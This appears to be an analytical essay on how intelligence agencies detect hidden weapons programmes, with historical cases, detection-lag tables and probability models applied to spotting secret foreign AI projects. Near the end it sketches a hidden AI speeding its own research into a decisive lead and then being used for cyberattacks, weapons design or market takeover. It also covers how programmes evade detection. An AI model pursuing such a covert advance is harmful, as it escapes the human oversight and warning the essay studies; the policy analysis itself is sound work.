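The new site counts against copying, which needs less computing power, and against a bluff, which would hardly justify the expense. But the site and the silence fit ordinary secret work as well as they fit a hidden model. Only the insider's report favours a hidden model over ordinary secret work, so if the insider is lying, no evidence against ordinary secret work remains. The copying is the only evidence against a hidden model, and it would no longer count if someone else did it. The service should therefore check the insider and the copying accounts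 before it pays for more photographs of the site.

Counting items of evidence treats weak and strong items alike. Likelihood ratios would avoid this. The method also can't rank an explanation that nobody has listed. In an experiment published in 2018, the psychologist David Mandel and colleagues found that intelligence analysts who used the method were no more accurate than those who didn't, and that averaging several analysts' answers improved accuracy more. The table is still useful for showing which piece of evidence a conclusion depends on.

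### Putting the sources together

Fusion means combining reports from people, intercepted messages, images and open sources such as company filings. Analysts judge how reliable a source is separately from how plausible its report sounds. They trace each report to its origin so that they don't count the same informant twice, and they look for points where different kinds of source ought to agree. For example, if an insider says that training began in March, electricity use at the training site should have risen that month.

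Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, draws on three decades in US government service to explain why secret nuclear programmes are hard to assess. Often only a human source can get close enough to a programme to learn what is going on. Services that lack such a source rely on those of allies, who may have biases or motives of their own, and can't question the source directly. Detection can also depend on luck, as in 1995, when American analysts discovered India's preparations for a nuclear test through a chance sighting.

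Open sources can provide more information than governments sometimes expect. In July 2025, The Washington Times (2025) described a private report that gave the addresses, status, computing capacity and main backers of 207 Chinese AI data centres. More than a year later, Epoch AI's public database, which has a stricter standard of evidence for each site, listed three Chinese sites. The longer list would help an analyst decide where to look, but the analyst would need to check it before using it to estimate total computing power.

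Agencies can also hold the right information without using it. American intelligence gave no warning of India's first nuclear explosion in May 1974. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (2021) quotes the official post-mortem, which found that analysts had paid "scant attention" to the few reports about Indian intentions. Intelligence collectors had generally assumed that someone else was responsible for finding hard evidence.

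One proposed remedy is to put a single office in charge. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence on the German bomb succeeded because General Leslie Groves controlled it centrally, and that intelligence on the Soviet bomb failed because nobody had the same control. Central control probably helped, but Allied armies were also advancing into Germany, where investigators could seize documents and question physicists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union.

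### Do agencies see too much or too little?

Alexander Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what historians later learned. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time. When they were wrong, they usually underestimated a country's progress, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

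Other scholars have found that American agencies overpredicted the spread of nuclear weapons, largely because they paid too much attention to which countries could build a bomb and too little to which ones wanted to. President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not built an arsenal. *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes how the United States overestimated some nuclear programmes and underestimated others.

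The two findings mostly measure different things. Suppose 20 countries could build a bomb, an agency gives each a 40 per cent chance of doing so within 15 years, and four do. The agency expected eight, so it overpredicted the spread. If the agency also thought each of those four was two years further from a bomb than it was, it underestimated their progress. Warnings can also prevent what they predict if they lead other governments to pressure a country that is considering a bomb.

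Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether agencies habitually exaggerate. In his study of India and Argentina, Bollfrass finds that agencies exaggerated mainly when they expected an arms race. In the 1960s, for example, British and American analysts assumed that India would respond quickly to China's bomb, and overstated how soon it could have one of its own. Their focus on China later contributed to their missing India's preparations for its 1974 test. Analysts were generally better at judging what a country could do than what it intended, and more information about intentions did not reliably help.

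Estimates of Chinese AI involve both kinds of question. Everyone knows that Chinese companies are trying to build frontier models, so the record of estimates of known nuclear programmes suggests that surprises will more often come from underestimating their progress. Asking whether a particular military site contains a secret AI project is more like asking which countries will build a bomb, a question that has often led to false alarms. Bollfrass also found that estimates were worse for large and complex programmes and for those that relied on imports, and better where international inspectors were present. China's AI industry is large, relies partly on foreign chips and has no international inspectors.

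Individual officials tend to be overconfident when they answer quickly, especially about statements they believe. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they thought 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, and statements they thought 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Because the first error is larger, Friedman describes a bias towards false positives.

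The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows how much this matters. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. For the 90 per cent judgements the average was

0.57 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.43 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.35.

Someone who knew nothing and always answered 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

These were quick survey answers, and finished intelligence estimates may be better. Friedman cites one study that found a Canadian intelligence unit underconfident across 1,514 forecasts, and another that found American nuclear estimates began overconfident and improved. Slow work by teams could explain why Bollfrass found so few errors. But ministers and generals often have to judge quickly, and may make up their minds before a careful estimate reaches them. Two minutes of training made the officials in Friedman's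 study noticeably less overconfident.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American analysts knew that Soviet engineers could build such missiles but had little evidence of how many they were building. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. In August 1958 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to have 100 intercontinental missiles in service in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962.

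John Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Later estimates were lower, but one in June 1961 still credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force argued for more and the Navy for far fewer. By then the United States had begun to recover film from its Corona satellites, which could photograph the areas that the U-2 had missed. In September a new estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, less than a tenth of even the low end of the June estimate, while the United States had several dozen.

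The analysts had mistaken the Soviet Union's ability to build many missiles for a decision to build them. The first Soviet missile was clumsy and expensive, so Nikita Khrushchev chose to build only a few and wait for a better one. But he boasted in public that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had little incentive to doubt him.

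According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of its work on the Soviet Union, analysts also leaned towards the worst plausible case because of their attitude to risk. They thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. They almost never considered that Soviet plans might partly be a response to American ones.

It is hard to say how much difference the mistake made. Shapley's *Promise and Power* recounts that Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took office wanting to close the supposed gap quickly, and chose to speed up production of submarine-launched Polaris missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. It would have built many of these anyway, partly because its bombers really were vulnerable to surprise attack. But McNamara said in 1967 that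 with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The Soviet Union, now visibly behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to catch up, and later built a huge arsenal of its own.

### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 another American national estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including probably 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and had restarted its nuclear programme. It forecast that Iraq would be able to make a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009. The main physical evidence for the nuclear claim was that Iraq had ordered high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists thought they were probably for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence office did not accept that Iraq had restarted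 the programme.

Much of the evidence on biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curve Ball, who told German intelligence about mobile laboratories. Hansen reports that serious doubts about him were still unresolved when Secretary of State Colin Powell used his claims at the United Nations in February 2003. Curve Ball later admitted he had made the story up. American analysts had several reports about the laboratories, but most came from him, so the number of reports made the evidence look stronger than it was.

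The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their investigators searched for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. The United Nations had supervised the destruction of most of its declared chemical weapons by 1994. Before the invasion, international inspectors had reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The war and the violence that followed killed almost 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the United States about $800 billion in direct spending. The estimate contributed to the decision to invade, but the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein and might have gone to war on a more cautious estimate.

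The analysts' starting point was understandable. During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials announced that air strikes had crippled a small Iraqi nuclear programme. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) recounts that the programme was much larger, and less damaged, than the officials had believed. After that, analysts readily took missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. They gave little weight to another explanation, that Saddam had destroyed his weapons but wanted his neighbours to think he still had some. That explanation should have had its own column in a table like Heuer's.

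Missing one threat has led officials to exaggerate the next in other cases too. The CIA failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 and then China's entry into the war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, the head of the US Air Force soon warned that war with the Soviet Union could be eight months away. Bollfrass finds that after Western agencies failed to foresee India's 1974 nuclear test, they overestimated how much India wanted nuclear weapons.

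### The DeepSeek surprise

American intelligence can also be surprised by something barely hidden, as it was by DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, says the agencies were "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He also says they track Chinese AI badly and have few sources inside Chinese technology companies. Their secret reports may have been better than he suggests, but Warner is one of the few outsiders who can read many of them.

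DeepSeek had published most of the clues. A February 2024 paper described the training method that DeepSeek later used to teach R1 to reason. In May the company released a model so cheap to run that larger Chinese companies cut their prices. In November it released a public preview of R1, about two months after OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. On 26 December it released V3, the model it built R1 on, with a long technical report that included the computing time used. An agency could have learned all of this without a spy if it had people who read machine-learning papers and could tell a policymaker why they mattered.

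The table method would not have helped much, because the mistake came earlier, in deciding what to watch. A short list of indicators might have helped. For example, the indicator "A Chinese laboratory reproduces a new type of American model within three months" would have triggered a report in November 2024. DeepSeek gave everyone a reason to pay attention, but a year and a half later, in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also took Silicon Valley by surprise, according to the Korea Times.

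The surprise also led many people to mistake DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million for the full cost of building a frontier model. Later findings made its success look less mysterious. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had relied partly on restricted American chips.

### Hiding strength and pretending to have it

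A rival can deceive observers into overestimating or underestimating its capability. According to RAND's study of covert nuclear programmes, Iraq, South Africa and India each ran a coordinated deception that lasted years and involved thousands of people. South Africa admitted building bombs only after it had dismantled them, and American officials learned of India's 1998 test from CNN. Syria hid a reactor inside an ordinary-looking building. A former Argentine official, whom Bollfrass quotes, recalled staging a false visit for an American nuclear attaché who had asked to inspect a suspicious site. The attaché left without talking to anyone and lost his post.

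Feigning strength can be rational. Khrushchev wanted to deter the United States without paying for hundreds of missiles, and Saddam wanted to deter Iran. A government with mediocre AI might hint at a secret breakthrough for similar reasons, and a company might do so to attract investors. Leaders may also believe the false claims they make. In 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a scientist working for him had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Foreign physicists did not believe it, and Perón closed the project the following year.

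Deception is hardest to maintain where several independent sources should agree. A disguised data centre still needs power and cooling, so its electricity supply may not match the building's supposed purpose. Feigned strength usually lacks the expensive parts of the real thing. Hundreds of Soviet missiles would have needed launch sites and transport, but the satellites found only a few sites. An AI owner that boasted of a secret model but never solved a new problem chosen by outsiders would deserve similar doubt. A rival's refusals can also be informative. India's refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped foreign analysts see that it wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

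The RAND study proposes sorting observations by type, judging whether they form a pattern of long-term deception, and then deciding what else to collect. The last step is essential because an analyst who suspects deception can explain away any evidence against it. The analyst has to name in advance an observation that would count against the theory and that the supposed deceiver could not easily arrange.

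### What agencies are now asked to do

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* tells intelligence agencies, CAISI, the Energy Department and White House offices to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also calls for regular comparisons of how quickly American and rival security services are adopting AI.

In December 2025, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, set up a Pentagon committee that must assess how adversaries might use AI, including any attempt to build artificial general intelligence. The public part of its report is due by 31 January 2027. Another section of the act, summarised in Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26* (2025), required a strategy within 60 days for collecting and sharing foreign intelligence on emerging technologies.

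Two bills for 2027 would go further. The Senate's version would require a risk analysis at least 90 days before the government licenses exports of AI technology, and a three-year trial in which the NSA shares intelligence with leading AI developers. It would also write existing standards for intelligence analysis into law. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) wants a larger role for the NSA's AI Security Center and better use of open sources, which would address the weakness that DeepSeek exposed.

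Agencies' work on public models is easier to see than their work on hidden ones. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the audit found no public record of how agencies use the results, and could not verify progress on 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations. Secret collection may have improved a great deal since Warner complained about it without outsiders knowing.

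### Which mistake costs more

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act on a real hidden capability. If *p* is the probability that the capability exists, acting is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss would be ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the government should act once *p* passes 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If it would be only twice as harmful, the threshold is 33 per cent. A 17 per cent chance that a laboratory has a secret model would justify action in the first case but not in the second.

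The Cold War analysts who leaned towards the worst case in effect assumed that *F* was small, which is a poor assumption when the rival reacts. If Washington wrongly concluded that China had a secret frontier model, American companies might cut safety testing and abandon a planned slowdown. Chinese officials might then speed up in response, without knowing that the Americans had acted on a mistake. The race would also be hard to stop once the mistake was discovered, because each side would by then have stronger models and more reason to fear the other's.

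Missing a rival's capability could be worse still. A government that slowed its own AI development because it believed it had an eight-month lead might discover that it was behind, perhaps after a cyberattack it could not stop, and would then have fewer choices than if it had known earlier. The CIA failed to foresee the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but analysts identified them before they were operational, and Bollfrass thinks this probably improved the odds of a peaceful outcome.

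The threshold also depends on the action being considered. Collecting more intelligence, protecting model weights better and questioning the other government privately do little harm if the alarm is false, so they make sense at a probability of a few per cent. Abandoning a slowdown or withdrawing from an agreement should require much stronger evidence. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq, despite its faults, might have justified longer inspections, which would have done far less harm than the war.

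Analysts can estimate *p*, but they have no special authority over *F* and *M*. Daley cites the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a result from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

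## How long detection takes

A government that waits for better evidence gives its rival more time. How much more depends on how quickly outsiders can find a hidden programme. Detection times in past cases range from a few weeks to almost two decades, partly because they are measured from different starting points.

### Three lags for one reactor

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons. France agreed in October 1957 to supply a large reactor, and digging began near Dimona, in the Negev desert, by about 1958. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) dates the American discovery to late 1960. That was more than five years after Ben-Gurion began his search, more than three after the French deal and about two after digging started. Detection still came more than six years before the first working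 weapon, since Bunk, a history site, reports that Israel assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the June 1967 war.

The United States learned about the reactor near Beersheba in late July 1960, when an employee of the American company that had installed a small research reactor in Israel spoke to US diplomats in Tel Aviv. An Israeli oil executive had told him that French workers were building a 60 MW power reactor there, and he understood that they had been working on it for about two years. The news took weeks to reach nuclear specialists in Washington, who sent out questions in October with only routine priority. Military attachés photographed the site, where the reactor's dome was plainly visible. On 8 December, American agencies formally concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that making plutonium for weapons was at least one of its main purposes.

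Washington had earlier clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor, and analysts assumed he meant the small American one. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American atomic energy official that Norway was selling Israel heavy water, which some reactors need. A memo reporting this got no further than middle-ranking officials until December 1960. If analysts had successfully followed up the 1958 remark, they could have detected the French-supplied reactor about six months after the deal instead of three years after it.

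The lag also depends on who is looking and what they want to know. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* recounts that in 1974 West German intelligence could say only that Israel had possessed enough plutonium for four or five bombs since 1970. In 1985, 18 years after Israel assembled its first devices, the West Germans still had no proof that it had nuclear weapons.

### Eight programmes compared

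The table gives each lag from the decision, from the start of building and from when the system worked, with the starting years in brackets. "Early" means outsiders found the programme before the system worked.

| Programme | When outsiders found it | From decision | From start of building | From working capability | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor | Late 1960 | 5 years (1955) | 2 years (1958) | 6 years early (1967) | A businessman's tip, then photographs |
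| Soviet atomic bomb | September 1949 | 4 years (1945) | 3 years (1946) | Under a month (August 1949) | Radioactive particles in the air |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1989 | 18 years (1971) | 16 years (1973) | At least 10 years (by 1979) | A senior defector |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1991 | About 9 years (1982) | About 4 years (1987) | About 1 year (1990) | A defector, then inspectors |
| Iran's Natanz plant | August 2002 | 17 years (1985) | About 1 year (2001) | About 1 year early (2003) | An announcement by an exile group |
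| Iran's Fordow plant | September 2009 | Unknown | About 3 years (2006) | 2 years early (2011) | Western intelligence |
| Syria's reactor | Spring 2007 | 10 years (1997) | 6 years (2001) | Months early (2007) | Photographs from inside the building |
| China's prototype chip-lithography machine | December 2025 | 6 years (2019) | Unknown | Under 1 year (early 2025) | Insiders who spoke to reporters |

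Outsiders detected the programmes a median of nine years after the decision to start them and three years after building began. They found half before the programmes worked.

Some of the dates are debatable. For the Soviet bomb, the table counts from 20 August 1945, when, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a committee under Lavrenty Beria took charge of the work. Counting from Stalin's smaller project of 1942 would make the lag seven years. For Natanz, the table counts from the start of Iran's work on centrifuges, long before anyone chose the site. For Fordow, it uses the date of the public announcement, although American officials said they had known about the site for years. The true lags for governments may therefore be shorter than those in the table, at least for the Iranian and Chinese cases.

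### Why some lags were short

Among these cases, the Soviet bomb was detected soonest after it first worked, because a nuclear explosion in the open air scatters particles that winds carry across oceans. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, on 3 September, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters (Burr 2009). This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes.

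The analysts didn't assume that this one was different. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (9 September 1949) listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause, along with volcanoes and gas from America's own plutonium works at Hanford. British aircraft then collected more samples, the US Navy found traces in rainwater, and two laboratories separately identified fresh fission products. Analysts used weather records to trace the particles back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

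The Americans had routinely run their network of sampling flights only since the spring of 1949, so they might well have missed a test a year earlier. Lehman (2016) finds that this detection system supplied most of the hard evidence on Soviet nuclear capabilities until U-2 flights began in 1956.

The test surprised Washington even though everyone knew the Soviet Union wanted a bomb. Three days before Truman's announcement, a CIA office that had taken little interest in scientific intelligence repeated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Jackson attributes the surprise partly to the belief that a backward, authoritarian country could not progress so quickly.

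### Why others took so long

The Soviet biological programme employed about 65,000 people, yet it stayed largely hidden for 18 years. Even at its lower leak rate per person, Grimes's model would give a secret shared by that many people about a one in five chance of exposure each year. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, the KGB watched them constantly, and they had no free press to turn to. From outside, their laboratories and fermenters looked like those of the drug industry, and many of the sites also made medicines.

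An accident gave outsiders their best early evidence. In April 1979 about 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after staff failed to replace a filter, and dozens of people downwind died. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources, including a doctor who knew that some patients' symptoms did not fit the official story of contaminated meat. Dating detection to these accounts, instead of to the first high-level defection in 1989, would halve the lag between the decision and its detection. But the accounts concerned one accident at one plant, and the programme had 40 to 50 facilities.

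A small programme can take just as long to expose. Iraq restarted its biological weapons work in 1983 with a staff that Smithson puts at about 500. United Nations inspectors entered the country in 1991 but did not get Iraq to admit making the weapons until 1995.

Iraq's uranium enrichment escaped notice partly because it used large electromagnets, a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that few foreign analysts were looking for. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a defector described the equipment, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away.

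American agencies gathered signs of Syria's covert nuclear reactor for years without being able to tell what they meant. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), they noticed contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear organisations in 2001, and judged by 2003 that the contacts were probably nuclear. In 2005 they learned that the two countries had a project somewhere in eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates, but its outside was already complete. Thin outer walls and a false roof hid its shape, and no cooling system or large power supply was visible.

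Dozens of photographs taken inside the building settled the question in the spring of 2007. They showed a reactor vessel and control-rod openings like those at North Korea's Yongbyon plant, and analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* reports that the head of Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, briefed the White House in April. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September, when it could have been weeks or months from starting.

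The Chinese case is the closest to AI. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. In April, when the machine was already producing ultraviolet light, ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. His estimate could still be right, because the prototype had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In 2026 Reuters still described the machine as years from production. Outsiders therefore found the project at least two years before its first working chip was due.

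### Programmes that nobody found

The table leaves out every programme that is still secret, so its lags probably understate how long hidden programmes usually take to detect. This matters most for recent programmes. One that began five years ago can appear in the table only if outsiders found it in less than five years. If the true average lag were 3.3 years, and a programme that was still secret had the same chance of being found each year, the programmes found within five years would have an average lag of only 1.9 years.

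Eight cases are too few to support precise averages. Seven of them concern weapons, and companies' secrets may come out sooner because companies have customers, investors and staff who change jobs. For example, rumours of the American laboratories' cryptographic results spread before the companies confirmed them.

### A constant chance of discovery

The simplest model of detection assumes that a programme faces the same risk of discovery at every moment. If *r* is the yearly detection rate, the chance that the programme is still hidden after *t* years is

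e^(−*rt*).

If *r* is 0.3, outsiders have a 26 per cent chance of finding the programme in its first year. After six months 86 per cent of such programmes are still hidden, and after five years 22 per cent are. The median lag is ln 2 ÷ *r*, or about 2.3 years. Detection at this rate is therefore of little help in an emergency lasting six months, even though outsiders find most programmes within five years.

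The historical medians imply even lower rates. The median detection time of three years from the start of building gives an *r* of about 0.23, and the median of nine years from the decision gives about 0.08. To have an even chance of finding a programme within six months, observers would need an *r* of about 1.4, six times the rate measured from the start of building.

In practice *r* changes as a programme grows. If outsiders can discover it in several independent ways, the rates add up:

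*r* = *r*(people) + *r*(sites) + *r*(purchases) + *r*(use).

A project leaves little evidence while a few people are planning it in an office. Construction adds more, because it involves workers and suppliers and can be photographed. Using the finished capability can add much more, as the Soviet test did, but may add almost none if the use stays within one laboratory.

Suppose *r* is 0.1 during a year of planning and 0.3 during two years of building. The chance that the programme is still secret when the system starts working is e^(−0.7), or about 50 per cent. After another six months, the chance falls to 23 per cent if the owner uses the system openly enough to raise *r* to 1.5, but only to 43 per cent if the owner uses it only in-house and *r* stays at 0.3.

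A single rate also ignores differences between programmes. If half of all secret programmes were easy to find, with an *r* of 1, and half were hard, with an *r* of 0.05, 39 per cent would still be hidden after five years, and nearly all of those would be hard ones. An analyst who used the average rate of 0.525 would expect only 7 per cent to remain hidden. Success in finding careless programmes is therefore poor evidence that observers would soon find a careful one.

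### When hiding improves faster than finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a contest between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help outsiders detect them. They score the first group *P* and the second *D*, and call the difference the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI = *P* − *D*.

They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 in 2025, so detection starts well ahead. *P* then follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI and manufacturing tools improve quickly until physical limits slow them down:

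*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)),

where *g* sets the speed. *D* rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, since governments have usually improved their monitoring only after a crisis. The chance of detecting a secret weapons programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The chance of detection is almost 100 per cent at the start, 55 per cent when the two scores are equal, and never less than 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years, and calculate the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. They repeat the calculation with a large early investment in detection, which raises *D* by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the scores. They also try a version in which more states take the risk once hiding becomes easy.

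| Time for *P* to double at first | Basic model | With early investment | If easy hiding tempts more states | Tempted states and early investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the basic model, the investment works well when progress is slow but barely helps when it is fast. With a doubling time of seven months, *P* overtakes *D* after about 13 months without the investment and about 17 months with it, so a very ambitious monitoring programme delays the crossover by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that when progress is this fast, governments would do better to control the technologies themselves or to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

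They present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, which is wise because they chose most of the numbers by judgement. They support their rate of attempts partly with a count of the secret programmes that outsiders have found since 1991, which omits any that went undetected. They also report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest case. That doesn't seem to follow from their equation, since a well-hidden programme's chance of escaping detection would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent.

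The paper finds that when hiding is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size, a result that depends less on the exact numbers. Timing should matter in the same way for hidden AI, because a method that arrives after the rival's system is working can no longer give early warning.

### Detection lag and the pace of AI

The seven-month doubling time comes from an estimate of how fast some AI abilities are improving. At that rate, an ability grows about 35-fold in three years, the median lag between the start of building and detection. If the ability were measured by the length of task a system can complete, a system that could handle one-hour tasks at the start would handle tasks of nearly a working week by the time observers detected it.

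The public gap between American and Chinese models is seven to nine months. A three-year detection lag is at least four times as long, so a hidden project could go from well behind to well ahead before outsiders noticed. With an *r* of 0.3, a secret Chinese project running at twice the normal research speed would need 14 months to match the best unreleased American model, and would have a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden that long.

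This comparison may be too pessimistic, because nuclear programmes are slow and many of their observers could wait years for better evidence. Governments also know which companies build frontier AI and can watch them closely. But much of what they need to find is change inside known buildings, which satellite photographs would not show.

### Whether a decisive advance could take months

The most worrying possibility is that a hidden AI gains a decisive lead, one too large for rivals to resist or catch up with, before outsiders detect it. The argument begins with an AI that can do most AI research. Its owner uses it to build a better one, which does the research faster, and so on. Suppose the first year's worth of progress takes six months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before. Four years' worth of progress would then take

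6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 11.25 months.

With an *r* of 0.3, the project would have a 75 per cent chance of staying hidden for that long. The owner could then use the resulting system to attack computer networks, design weapons or take over markets. Economic statistics would come too late because of the diffusion lag and the time needed to collect and publish them.

The conclusion depends heavily on how quickly the steps shorten. If each step took only 10 per cent less time than the one before, the same progress would take almost 21 months. The steps could also stop shortening, because experiments need computing power and large training runs take time however clever the researchers are. Nobody has good evidence yet on how far such a process would go.

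One reply is that such a project needs a lot of hardware, and a large data centre takes one to 3.6 years to build, during which satellites can see it. Epoch AI notes that low-resolution images of a site are available about every three days, although clouds can hide it. If a large site had an *r* of 1 during two years of construction, outsiders would have an 86 per cent chance of finding it before it opened.

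This reply is strong when the owner has to build something new, but weaker when the owner already has the chips, because the slow, visible construction is already finished. A company could switch a known data centre from serving customers to secret research in much less time than it took to build. Outsiders would have learned from the construction what the company might do, but not when the secret research started.

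An advantage also has little effect until somebody uses it. A government that wants to frighten a rival with its AI has to reveal something about it, and an army has to train with new weapons. Both uses raise *r*. But an owner can keep AI research and codebreaking in-house. Germany, for example, never discovered that the British were reading Enigma. An owner could therefore put off the revealing uses until it had a much larger lead.

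The best reply may be that rivals make progress too, and what matters is the lead over them. A laboratory that makes four years' worth of progress in 11 months gains about three years on a rival moving at normal speed, and less if the rival's own AI has also begun to speed up its research. Laboratories a few months apart may well find similar methods at about the same time. Even a monopoly need not be decisive. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But the United States had few bombs at first, and an AI that could be copied onto many chips would not face quite the same limit.

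Detection also has to leave time for a response. If *A* is the time until the rival can use a decisive advantage, *L* is the detection lag from the same starting point and *R* is the time needed to respond, the warning is useful only if

*L* + *R* < *A*.

In Syria, about five months passed between the White House briefing and the air strike. If a decisive AI advance took 11 months and a response took five, observers would have to find the project within six. At an *r* of 0.3, they would have only a 14 per cent chance. Cohen and Burr argue that finding Dimona a year or two earlier might have ended the project, since early American pressure could have made France and Norway withdraw. The United States had more than six years between the discovery and the first devices, but it never applied enough pressure to stop Israel.

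### Traces that come before the capability

The most useful traces for early warning come from things an owner needs before the system can work, and past programmes left several kinds of them.

| Input trace | Example | Time before the system worked or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Special materials | Calcium for the Soviet bomb project, 1946 | Almost 3 years |
| Foreign supply | Norwegian heavy water for Israel, 1959 | 8 years |
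| Equipment purchases | North Korean buying for a Syrian site, 2002 | 5 years |
| Recruitment | Chinese offers to chip engineers abroad, 2019 | About 5 years |
| Construction | Large American data centres | 1 to 3.6 years |

An early trace still has to reach someone who understands it. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, recalls that in December 1946 an engineer from an East German chemical plant told the Americans that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Trucks took it to Berlin each afternoon in boxes labelled for a Soviet city, and the engineer thought it was for atomic explosives. Producers use calcium to extract uranium metal from compounds of the ore. This excellent clue came almost three years before the first Soviet atomic test, but the CIA office that estimated the date of the bomb did not take such reports into account.

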